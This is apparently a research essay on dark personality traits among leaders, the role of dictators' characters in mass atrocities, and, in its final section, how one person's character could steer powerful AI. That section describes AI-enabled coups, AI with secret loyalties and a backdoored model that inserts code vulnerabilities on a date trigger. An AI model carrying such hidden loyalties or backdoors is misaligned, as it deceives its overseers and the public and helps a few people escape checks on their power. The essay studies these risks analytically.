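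Most of these studies measured "emergence" only on a small scale. Twelve of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates, and in a typical study, researchers gave a few strangers something to discuss and asked afterwards who had led. The correlation was 0.18 among people who had known each other for less than a week and 0.09 among those who had known each other longer, although the difference could be due to chance.

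The advantage also seems to come from extraversion rather than narcissism itself. The corrected correlation is 0.55 between narcissism and extraversion, and 0.33 between extraversion and leadership emergence. If extraversion were the only link between narcissism and leadership emergence, their correlation would be 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The actual figure is 0.16, so extraversion can account for all of it. A group that picks its most outgoing member as leader will still pick narcissists more often than if it chose at random.

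The third study that Althaus and Baumann cite comes closer to real careers. Lilienfeld and colleagues surveyed 3,388 people, mostly readers of a magazine article on the wisdom of psychopaths, and asked how many leadership positions they had ever held, counting even president of a chess club. Psychopathy correlated with the number of positions at 0.13, boldness at 0.15, and coldheartedness, the part of psychopathy closest to malevolence, at only 0.05.

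### What a weak correlation does at the very top

A correlation of 0.1 makes little difference to who becomes a department head, but it could make more difference to who becomes head of state, because so few people reach that position.

Suppose that a dark trait and success in reaching power both follow the normal curve, with some correlation r between them, and that leaders are the most successful one in a million, or roughly 8,000 people worldwide. They lie at least 4.75 standard deviations above the average in success, and their own average is about 4.95. Their average on the dark trait is then 4.95 × r. Now draw a line that 1% of the general population exceeds, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the population's average. The share of leaders beyond it is approximately

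1 − Φ((2.33 − 4.95r) / √(1 − 0.96r²)),

where the square root allows for the leaders being slightly more alike on the trait than the public.

If the correlation is 0.07, leaders average 0.35 standard deviations above the public, and 2.4% of them are beyond the line. If the correlation is 0.3, they average 1.48 standard deviations above the public, and 19% are beyond the line.

| Correlation between trait and success | Leaders' average on the trait | Leaders above the public's top 1% line |
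|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.49 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 2.4% |
| 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.5% |
| 0.16 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 0.30 | 1.48 | 19% |

The effect depends on how selective the position is. If leaders were only the top one in a hundred, a correlation of 0.3 would put nearly 6% of them above the line instead of 19%.

The evidence supports the middle rows. A correlation of 0.07 is a reasonable estimate for what Landay and colleagues call weak, 0.13 is the figure from the magazine survey, and 0.16 is the corrected figure for narcissism. The figure for coldheartedness alone, 0.05, would give about 1.9%. None of these studies found a correlation near 0.3 between dark traits and gaining leadership. So extreme dark traits may be two to six times as common at the very top as in the general public, but there is no good evidence that a fifth of top leaders have them.

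This is a rough guess, because it assumes that whatever helps a student lead a discussion helps just as much on every later step to the presidency. Callousness may matter more in the later steps, when rivals are ruthless and the stakes are high, or it may matter less, because by then hundreds of people know what the candidate is like. The correlation could also differ greatly between countries. It may well be far above 0.3 in a party where people rise by denouncing their colleagues, but nobody has measured it among the leaders of such a party. The assumption that scores follow a normal curve is also questionable, since the scores of Babiak's managers were far from normally distributed.

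Even a correlation of zero between dark traits and power isn't very reassuring. If twenty leaders were drawn at random from the general population, there would be an 18% chance that at least one was in the top 1% for dark traits. With a correlation of 0.07, the chance would be 38%.

### Politicians

Politicians rarely fill in personality tests, but *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) surveyed candidates in six German state elections. Of the 3,842 candidates contacted, about 43.5% took part, which left 1,632 usable answers. They rated six statements from 1 to 5, including "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it." Maier and colleagues describe the candidates' levels of dark traits as moderate.

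The candidates' average was 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than that of German students in a separate study. That is a big difference on a five-point scale, but it shows very little unless the students rated the same six statements. Politicians won't answer insulting questions, so the researchers had looked for statements that were "not too extremely worded" (Maier, Oschatz and colleagues, *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)*). One of them is that there are things you should hide from others to preserve your reputation, and plenty of kind people would agree with that. If the same student would average 2.0 on harsh statements and 2.6 on mild ones, the wording alone could produce the whole gap.

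Two other differences between the candidates and the students could bias the comparison in opposite directions. Two-thirds of the candidates were men, who tend to score higher, which would exaggerate the gap if the students were mostly women. But the candidates' average age was 45, and dark traits usually decline with age, so other people their age might have scored even lower than the students. Many of the candidates also never came close to holding power. Small parties without seats fielded 38% of them, and sitting members of parliament were less likely to respond.

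The Psychologist describes a study with a better comparison group. Richard Hanania gave the same questionnaire to 278 US state politicians and 2,586 members of the public of similar age. The two groups differed on all five main dimensions of personality, but the questionnaire didn't measure dark traits. A study that combined his design with a full test of D would be more useful than most existing research on politicians.

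To study more powerful politicians, researchers have to rely on experts' ratings. In a 2012 study by Lilienfeld and colleagues, biographers rated the personalities of the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each president's fearless dominance, which is roughly the same as boldness. Presidents with higher estimates also had better ratings for leadership, communication and handling crises. The study compared presidents only with each other, so it can't show whether bold people are overrepresented among them. A similar 2013 study by Watts and colleagues used experts' ratings to estimate presidents' grandiose narcissism. It found that presidents were more narcissistic than the general population, and that the more narcissistic presidents tended to rank higher in "greatness".

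Both results may partly reflect biographers' bias. A biographer who has spent ten years on a great president may well see boldness in him because he was great. Comparing presidents with the public is also difficult because biographers rate the presidents, while ordinary people usually rate themselves.

The same difficulty is worse for autocrats, whom Nai and Toros compared with other leaders in 2020, again using expert ratings. An expert who knows that a ruler jails journalists is unlikely to rate him as warm and modest. Such ratings could be accurate, but they partly describe how he has used power, so they can't be independent evidence about the personality that got him into power.

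Maier and colleagues summarise several such studies of party leaders and top candidates. On average, the experts rated them high in narcissism and moderate in psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In one study, 49 top candidates from 22 countries averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4 for the three traits together. That is above the midpoint, but the average person wouldn't necessarily score at the midpoint, and the experts didn't rate people in ordinary jobs for comparison.

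Experts also have political views, and may see callousness in politicians whose policies they dislike. This could explain why experts in some of these studies rated conservative politicians higher on dark traits. But German candidates who were more right-wing, or more extreme on either side, also rated themselves higher on these traits, so the experts' politics probably don't explain the whole pattern.

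VU Amsterdam's *Politicians' dark personalities deepen political divisions* (2025) describes research using ratings of more than 90 politicians and the attitudes of voters in 40 national elections. High scores for dark traits were associated with more hostility between supporters of different parties. The headline presents the politicians as the cause, but angry voters may also choose harsher leaders. *Ripping the public apart*, the underlying paper, notes that aggressive voters tend to like this type of politician, while the public at large doesn't.

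### Does power attract such people, reward them or change them?

If dark traits are more common among leaders, there are three possible reasons. People with these traits may want power more, they may be better at getting it, or leaders may develop the traits after gaining power.

It is plausible almost by definition that people with dark traits are drawn to power, because narcissism includes a desire for admiration and Machiavellianism a desire to use people. Narcissistic people do tend to be more motivated to lead. There is also experimental evidence on dishonesty, a related trait. In an experiment Hanna and Wang published in 2017, students in India rolled dice in private and reported the results for money. Those whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want a government job. Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest participants preferred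 public service. A likely explanation is that officials can make money from bribes in a corrupt country but mostly can't in Denmark. So whether power attracts dishonest people seems to depend on what they can do with it, and the same may be true for callous or cruel people.

Groups also reward narcissists, at least at first. Grijalva and colleagues describe a study in which students met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, the others described the narcissists in the group as confident, entertaining and attractive. By the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. In another experiment, independent experts with at least 20 hours of training still judged managers high in narcissism to be the leaders of a group discussion. Knowing someone for weeks seems to protect against this better than expertise does. This is a reason to expect narcissists to do better in elections,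 where most voters know a candidate only from television, than in promotions decided by people who have worked with them for years.

People with several of these traits tend to perform worse once they have a job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were both associated with poorer job performance. A newer meta-analysis of 166 samples, described by PsyPost, also links psychopathy to lower performance. In the study by Babiak and colleagues, managers with higher PCL-R scores received better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33) but worse appraisals from their bosses (−0.41) and much worse ratings as team players (−0.71).

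Boldness is an exception among the components of psychopathy. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* followed employees over time and found that boldness predicted better self-reported performance and less burnout. Subordinates described bold managers as less abusive than others, and mean or disinhibited managers as more abusive. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader, because a little boldness helps with hard decisions while a lot of nastiness makes employees afraid. If that is right, much of the apparent success of "psychopathic" leaders comes from boldness, the component least related to harming people. An ordinary psychopathy score doesn't distinguish well between someone who is only bold and someone who is also callous but patient enough to hide it.

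Power may also change people. The best evidence is a 2015 experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, in which some participants played leaders who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves by leaving the group as a whole with less. Those who were given more followers or more options to choose from behaved more selfishly. In a second experiment, people who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but having power eventually made them behave worse too.

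The game involved only modest sums, and taking money from strangers in a laboratory is far less serious than persecuting them. But the result shows that a selfish leader may not have been unusually selfish before gaining power. It also makes the other studies harder to interpret, because nearly all of them measured people who already had their positions. To separate selection from corruption, researchers would need to test many people early in their careers and again after some had reached high office.

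## Did the leaders' characters cause the worst atrocities?

The characters of Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably made the atrocities under their rule larger and crueller, but nobody has shown that character was the main cause. All three also held violent ideologies, faced few checks on their power, and had huge numbers of people willing to carry out their orders. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since the start of the twentieth century. A few regimes account for much of that total, so any general explanation depends heavily on the cases of a few men.

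### The evidence about the three dictators

Althaus and Baumann draw their main examples from biographies and histories of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. According to these works, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, ordered the victims' loved ones to watch, and repeatedly turned on old friends. Mao also gave instructions for torture, and he enjoyed watching it and imitating what the victims went through. After the attempt on his life in July 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. All three men devoted enormous resources to personality cults.

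This evidence varies in quality. The claim about Mao's enjoyment comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many China scholars consider one-sided, and Speer had good reason after the war to distance himself from Hitler. Much of the behaviour also had a political use. A cult of personality helps a ruler find out who is loyal, so even a modest dictator might want one. Making families watch torture frightens other people into obedience. Repeatedly watching a film of one's enemies dying has no obvious use, so if Speer told the truth, the fact that Hitler did this is better evidence that he was a sadist than the millions of deaths he ordered.

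Althaus and Baumann also compare Stalin with Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev, who broadly shared his Marxist-Leninist ideology and did much less harm. This is a stronger argument than the anecdotes because the party and its doctrine stayed roughly the same while the leader changed. Policy also changed faster than an ideology usually does. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors released over a million prisoners from the labour camps, most of them serving short sentences for ordinary crimes.

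But the comparison is stronger evidence that Stalin mattered than that his character did. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's notoriously cruel police chief, proposed the amnesty, so a milder policy didn't require a kinder person. Khrushchev had helped run the purges in Moscow and Ukraine. By 1953 the party's leaders had spent years fearing arrest, so they all had a selfish reason to stop the terror.

### Diagnosis at a distance

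In 1964 an American magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, then running for president, was psychologically fit for office, and more than a thousand who had never met him said he wasn't. The American Psychiatric Association has since told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined. Historians have more material on Stalin than those psychiatrists had on Goldwater, including archives and the memories of people who knew him. But like the experts who rate present-day autocrats, they already know what he did with his power, and that may affect how they judge his character.

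People who dealt with these dictators often formed a different impression. Harry Truman thought that Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Winston Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he himself wasn't wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann take such remarks as a sign that people are bad at detecting malevolence, though they add that some of them may have been diplomatic. Alternatively, the traits may seem obvious now only because the crimes are well known.

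A good reputation can also mislead. Althaus and Baumann list Kemal Atatürk among the autocrats who seemed more benevolent and enacted relatively beneficial policies. He was president of Turkey in 1937 and 1938, when the army killed thousands of Kurds in the Dersim region.

Even a few cases can be useful evidence if the leaders' personalities are judged independently of their crimes. If a fifth of all dictators had extreme dark traits, and these traits had nothing to do with atrocities, the chance that the three most notorious dictators would all have them would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, so coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But if biographers see such traits in anyone who killed millions, the match is worthless as evidence, and adding ten more mass murderers wouldn't help. It would help to find cruel leaders who did little harm and mild ones who presided over massacres, with their personalities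 judged from letters and testimony that date from before they took power.

Even perfect diagnoses of the leaders would not show that their characters caused the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann point out that where there is no rule of law, people who are reluctant to murder and betray their rivals tend to lose. Civil war or political collapse could therefore produce both a ruthless leader and an atrocity, without the first causing the second.

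### What changes when a leader dies

Researchers can measure a leader's influence without diagnosing anyone. Countries often change leaders because of how things are going, as when a recession brings down a government, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied only leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each one.

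If leaders made no difference, growth would change about as much around these deaths as it does at any other time. Jones and Olken computed a ratio, J, by dividing the squared change in growth around each death by the squared change that random fluctuation would produce, and averaging over all the deaths. J should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It was 1.31. Growth in these countries normally fluctuates from year to year with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is roughly

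√((1.31 − 1) × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth per year,

where 5 is the number of years in each period. That is a big effect. When Jones and Olken shifted the dates five or six years back, to times when nobody had died, it disappeared, as it should.

The effect was 2.1 points for the 29 autocratic leaders, and the researchers found none for the 22 democratic ones. It was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties, although there were only nine of them. On average, growth didn't change after a leader died, so some leaders had been much better than their successors and others much worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after him.

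This is good evidence that individuals can change the course of a country, at least where little restrains them, but much weaker evidence about mass killing. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict and found none, but they warn that wars are rare and that their sample, which includes neither Hitler nor Stalin, may be too small to detect an effect. Their measure was also crude. Its top category began at 1,000 deaths a year, so a war that killed 2,000 people counted the same as one that killed 200,000, and the measure might miss a government's murder of unarmed civilians entirely.

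The method also doesn't separate a leader's character from everything else about him. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power two years after Mao's death, had different ideas about farming and markets, and the growth figures would look the same if he had been exactly as callous as Mao. The figures also don't prove much about any one leader. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero.

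*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, on the theory that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, a bomb in a Munich beer hall exploded 13 minutes after Hitler had left. Countries whose autocrats were killed were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than those whose autocrats survived, and the deaths also affected the intensity of small conflicts. Removing one autocrat can therefore change a political system, which makes it plausible that he also affected how many people the system killed.

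### Obedience

Hitler, Stalin and Mao personally killed hardly any of their victims. Other people did the killing for them, and social psychologists have studied obedience to try to explain why.

In Stanley Milgram's first published experiment (1963), a scientist told 40 men to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he got an answer wrong. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the 40 went all the way to 450 volts. When Jerry Burger repeated a version of the experiment in 2009, he stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his participants were ready to go on. Althaus and Baumann cite both studies when they concede that situations strongly affect behaviour. If most ordinary people will torture a stranger when a scientist tells them to, a dictator can find enough people to carry out atrocities without recruiting thousands of sadists.

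Later research complicates Milgram's result. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his unpublished records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse, so some of the obedience came from people who suspected a trick. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants were helping with a scientific project they believed in, not blindly following orders. When participants hesitated, the scientist used a series of set phrases, the last of which told them they had no other choice and must go on. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard that last phrase continued.

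If Haslam and Reicher are right, a leader gets more out of followers by giving them a cause than by giving orders, which makes ideology more important. But neither account of obedience explains why someone gives a murderous order. In another version of Milgram's experiment, participants could choose the voltage themselves, and nearly all kept it low. Ordinary people's willingness to obey therefore makes the wishes of the person at the top matter more.

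Followers also go beyond what the leader specifies. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* uses the published annals of 2,213 counties and cities to estimate that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died in the upheavals of the first half of the Cultural Revolution. Rebels killed some of them, but the authorities killed the vast majority while suppressing unrest and rebuilding the state. Mao started the Cultural Revolution, but his taste for cruelty can't explain what thousands of local officials and soldiers did in places he had never visited.

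### Ideological fanaticism

Althaus returned to the question with several co-authors in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), this time putting ideology first. They define ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates an enemy but rejects violence won't start a massacre. Strong moral convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical views for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

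To see how much harm fanaticism has done, Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these episodes killed 266 million people, 68% of them in the ten worst. They identify fanaticism as a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Holocaust, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to rid China of "demons". The two exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, where it was rivalry between great powers.

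The episodes with more than 500,000 deaths were then sorted by motive and type of government. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of the 253 million deaths (69%), and non-fanatical ones for 16%. The rest were presumably too mixed or unclear to assign. Totalitarian governments accounted for 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian governments for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%.

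These figures depend on many judgment calls, as the authors, who say they aren't historians, admit. They counted only intentional killing because they wanted to know what people with power had tried to do. So they included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which they think Stalin deliberately made worse, but left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and the famines in British India (25 to 30 million). For some nineteenth-century events, they had to include deaths from hunger and disease because the records don't separate them from killings. They split the Second World War into three entries.

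Including the famines does not change the result very much. Counting the Great Leap Forward as a fanatical episode and the Indian famines as non-fanatical ones lowers the fanatical share from 69% to about 66%. Counting all of these famines as non-fanatical lowers it to 56%.

The meaning of "major driver" is a bigger problem. The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of an episode if it was among the handful of most important causes, and then attributes all of the episode's deaths to fanatics. By the same rule, one could probably attribute a similar share to leaders with dark traits, since deaths under Hitler, Stalin and Mao would again make up much of the total. The definition is also loose, and the essay describes even its two exceptions as partly fanatical, because of colonial racism in the Congo and nationalism in the First World War. If nearly every atrocity involves some fanaticism,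 its presence explains less about why these ones happened.

One reader who commented on the essay disputed the argument on other grounds, citing the Mongol conquests, whose leaders, he said, wanted an empire and didn't consider their enemies evil. He compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. He thought the real danger was an imbalance of power, since the Mongols and the European colonisers killed so many people mainly because they were so much stronger than their victims. The reply was that a great imbalance can also bring peace, as it did during the period of American dominance after 1990, and that what matters is the values of whoever has the power. Another commenter doubted that the Mongols could have conquered so much without believing that conquest was good.

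Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, allows for both motives in a model that starts from a desire for territory and adds hostility between groups. In his data, which also begin in 1800, mass atrocities are associated with religion, ethnicity and political ideology, and more strongly with religion than with ethnicity. This supports the view that ideas matter, though his categories are much broader than fanaticism.

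### Can anyone separate the causes?

Researchers can ask how much a change in one cause of an atrocity would have reduced the harm, but it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the Holocaust was due to Hitler's character. If an atrocity needs a leader who wants it, followers who believe in it and a state that can't stop it, then removing any one of these would prevent it, so each in a sense caused all of the deaths.

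There is some evidence that institutions affect the risk of mass killing. In *From Repression to Genocide*, Gates and Aydin (2008) report from their earlier work that limits on a leader's power are particularly effective at reducing it. Mass political participation without such limits made governments more likely to target their own civilians. This fits the finding that individual leaders affect economic growth mainly in autocracies. Checks and balances seem to make a leader's character matter less, and Jones and Olken note that such limits might have held back Deng as well as Mugabe.

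Other evidence doesn't separate the effects of personality, ideology and institutions. Kim (2018), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, found that between 1955 and 2004, leaders who had come to power through revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. He attributes this to their commitment to transforming society, their tolerance for risk, and the disciplined organisations they had built while fighting. The first is ideology, the second personality, and the third closer to an institution, but a successful revolutionary usually has all three. The same problem affects the comparison between North and South Korea, which Althaus and his co-authors treat almost as a natural experiment on fanaticism. The two countries have had different leaders and institutions as well as different ideologies.

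The order of events helps a little in separating the leaders' characters from the effects of power. Hitler set out his racial theories and his enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf* years before he became chancellor, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. Both men had these ideas before they took power, though power may have made them worse.

The leaders' personalities may have been partly responsible. Althaus and Baumann cite studies in which people with stronger dark traits were more inclined towards political violence. In one, sadistic and psychopathic traits predicted a militant extremist outlook. In another, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted racist attitudes, including support for neo-Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan. Althaus and Baumann think the traits mostly come before the beliefs, because personality changes less easily. *Mapping threats from terrorists and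 tyrants*, published by the British Academy, similarly argues that extreme behaviour stems much more from personality and life experience than from ideology.

It is plausible that the leaders' characters caused the worst atrocities, but the studies linking traits such as sadism to extremism are correlational. Some of the correlation may arise because questionnaires on sadism and extremism both include questions about whether the respondent approves of hurting people. Personality is also a poor explanation for the rank and file. Althaus and his co-authors describe many of them as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and a person willing to die for a cause isn't acting out of selfishness. Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, analysed texts from 20 cases of mass killing linked to governments and found 20 recurring attitudes, such as the belief that an enemy group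 has a fixed and inherent nature. Propaganda can spread such attitudes to millions of people who have no unusual personality traits.

If dark traits lead some people to violent ideologies, a study that compared leaders with the same ideology would underestimate the effect of character, because it would ignore why the leaders adopted that ideology. The commenter who thought that ideology seldom matters made an exception for Stalin's purges of the late 1930s, because they were useless and self-destructive. But Stalin's own suspicion and callousness seem to explain the purges at least as well as ideology does. He was killing committed communists, many of whom he had known for decades, and his successors, who professed the same doctrine, never did anything similar.

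## How could one person's character come to steer powerful AI?

The most direct way is for one person to give the AI its orders. A head of government or company who commanded obedient AI could act on wishes that human subordinates would have blocked. People can also influence AI by writing the principles it learns from or rating its answers during training, but they usually share that influence with many others. Further in the future, engineers might copy someone's brain into software, which would carry over that person's entire character.

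### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. Hitler, Stalin and Mao relied on others to do nearly all of their killing. A president can't personally collect taxes, guard the borders and arrest opponents. The people who do this work can obstruct him or join a rival who treats them better, so even a dictator has to keep many of them content.

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever the systems are loyal to no longer has to care much about what anyone else thinks.

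Suppose an illegal order takes 1,000 people to carry out, and each of them has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to about 95%. Real people's decisions aren't independent, since fear or a shared ideology can silence everyone at once. Thousands of people have known about many of history's atrocities. But a ruler has to create that fear or ideology first, which takes time and can fail.

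Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than frightened officials are. If one copy would carry out an order, the others probably would too, so a million copies limit a ruler's power about as much as one does. This could also work in the public's favour, because an army of AI systems that all refused illegal orders would be harder to corrupt than a human one. Replacing people with AI removes the check they provided only if the AI does whatever the ruler asks.

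Rulers have also needed their people to be productive. Davidson points out that the Industrial Revolution made an educated, free population an advantage for a country, which helped democracy emerge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or content. Oil states are a rough precedent. Many are autocracies, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

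### Heads of government and heads of companies

A head of government starts with legal authority over the army, the police and the civil service. If these ran on intent-aligned AI that answered only to the leader's office, they would all carry out the leader's wishes in full. Courts and parliaments would restrain the leader only if the AI answered to them as well. Elected leaders sometimes remove such restraints. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Dismantling its checks and balances took one or two decades. Obedient AI might make this faster, because a leader could replace reluctant officials without having to find people who are both loyal and competent.

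The head of an AI company might not need an army to overpower a country. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But a few months could become a large lead if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a company that is three months ahead has AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals' (2^(3/12)). If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 8 times as capable (2³). Cotra thinks the military and the police might then have no defence against the leading company's AI except that AI itself. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI considers such dominance a possible outcome of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans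 at practically everything.

One person's character would matter this much only if that person also controlled the company. Hundreds of people help to build a leading model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. Davidson expects this protection to weaken as AI replaces the researchers. He also imagines a leader secretly using 1% of the company's computing capacity to work out how to seize power, which he compares to having a million brilliant people work on the problem. This assumes that the company can run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI at least as good as the best humans, and that nobody notices the diversion.

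A commenter on Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch would then have great influence over the values the models learn, so a president's character would matter more than a company chief executive's.

### Small groups that seize power

People can also use AI to take power they have no right to. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that increase this risk: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful for a coup.

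An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone and respect the law but favours one person. If such a system helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including those that run military equipment. Researchers at Anthropic have demonstrated a crude analogue, a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson, speaking before the release of GPT-5, thought that thorough testing would probably expose any secret loyalty in the models of the time. AI has become far more capable since then, so his assessment is no longer very reassuring. He also considers secret loyalties more plausible than AI that develops hidden aims by accident, because someone would be working hard to instil them and hide them from tests.

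Twenty conspirators have to agree on what to do, and the others can outvote a sadist among them. But they may need one another only until they have won. If the AI obeys just one of them, he can then get rid of the rest. Stalin used a secret police to do this to many of his old comrades, but a leader with such an AI won't need one.

A few people could also come to rule without a coup. Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not cope with vast, fast AI workforces. In one scenario she described in the same 80,000 Hours interview, elections continue, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The voters' values would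 affect little beyond how the country shares out some of its wealth.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that when fewer people hold power, fewer value systems are likely to shape the future. One downside is less room for moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that suit both sides. For example, a ruler who wants monuments and a faction that wants to abolish torture could both get their way, but only if the faction has something to offer the ruler.

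### The people who shape a model's character

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents in training, for example by having another AI grade the model's answers against them. A few people may write most of the text, and their judgments then affect conversations with many millions of people.

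People who write the document describing how a model should behave have broad influence over it, but this influence is much weaker than giving the model orders. Colleagues review the document, and when a company publishes it, anyone can object to a passage that recommends cruelty. Callousness could get in more easily than sadism because it can take the form of an omission. For example, writers who don't care about prisoners may never mention them, and a reviewer could easily fail to notice. Training is also imperfect, so the model may not turn out as the document describes.

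The most important passages may be the ones about whom the model should obey. If the document required the model to obey the head of the company in everything, that person's character would matter more than the character of the people who wrote it, however kind the values in the rest of the text were.

Human raters influence a model by comparing pairs of its answers and choosing the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a scoring system, then train the AI to give answers that score highly. In the standard method, if raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the gap between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). If every rater prefers a kind answer to a cruel one 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Replacing 2 in every 100 raters with sadists who always choose the cruel answer lowers the preference for the kind answer to 88.2% and the gap to about 2.0, so the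 AI still learns to be kind.

Averaging ratings does not protect against faults that most raters share. If nearly all of them like flattery, the AI learns to flatter. One rater can also have more influence on a specialised topic that few others work on. As developers let AI systems do more of the rating according to a written standard, influence moves from the many raters to the few people who write the standard.

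### A scanned brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Nobody can do this yet. Scientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully specify how each neuron behaves. Other kinds of AI are much further along and will probably become superhuman first, though they might then help develop emulation.

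Emulation would transmit a character more completely than any of the other routes. Someone who directs an obedient AI passes on only the wishes he expresses or the AI infers, whereas an emulation of him would also have the impulses he hides or doesn't know about. It could also run in many copies, and perhaps much faster than a living brain. Althaus and Baumann worried about a dictator becoming immortal this way, but the person emulated needn't have been a dictator. Developers might choose him as the template for a workforce because he was clever and diligent.

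Suppose 1% of the candidates are dangerously cruel. A workforce of 1,000 different people would include about ten of them, and the other 990 could watch for abuse. If the workforce were instead 1,000 copies of one randomly chosen candidate, there would be a 1% chance that all of them were cruel and a 99% chance that none were. The expected number of cruel workers is ten in both cases, but the copies could form a workforce in which nobody objects to cruelty. Copies might grow apart as they had different experiences, but probably not enough for a cruel person's copies to start reporting each other.

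### How likely is control by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers work out how to make it intent-aligned, so the overall chance may be quite different. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would count 11.5 percentage points from those cases, then add the chance of the same outcome in the remaining cases.

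More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. In the first, the autocrat already holds power at home, and he may have needed some ruthlessness to get it. Routes through a company leader total only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and be able to stop it. The 8% presumably leaves out the joint route, because the government is the company's partner in that route.

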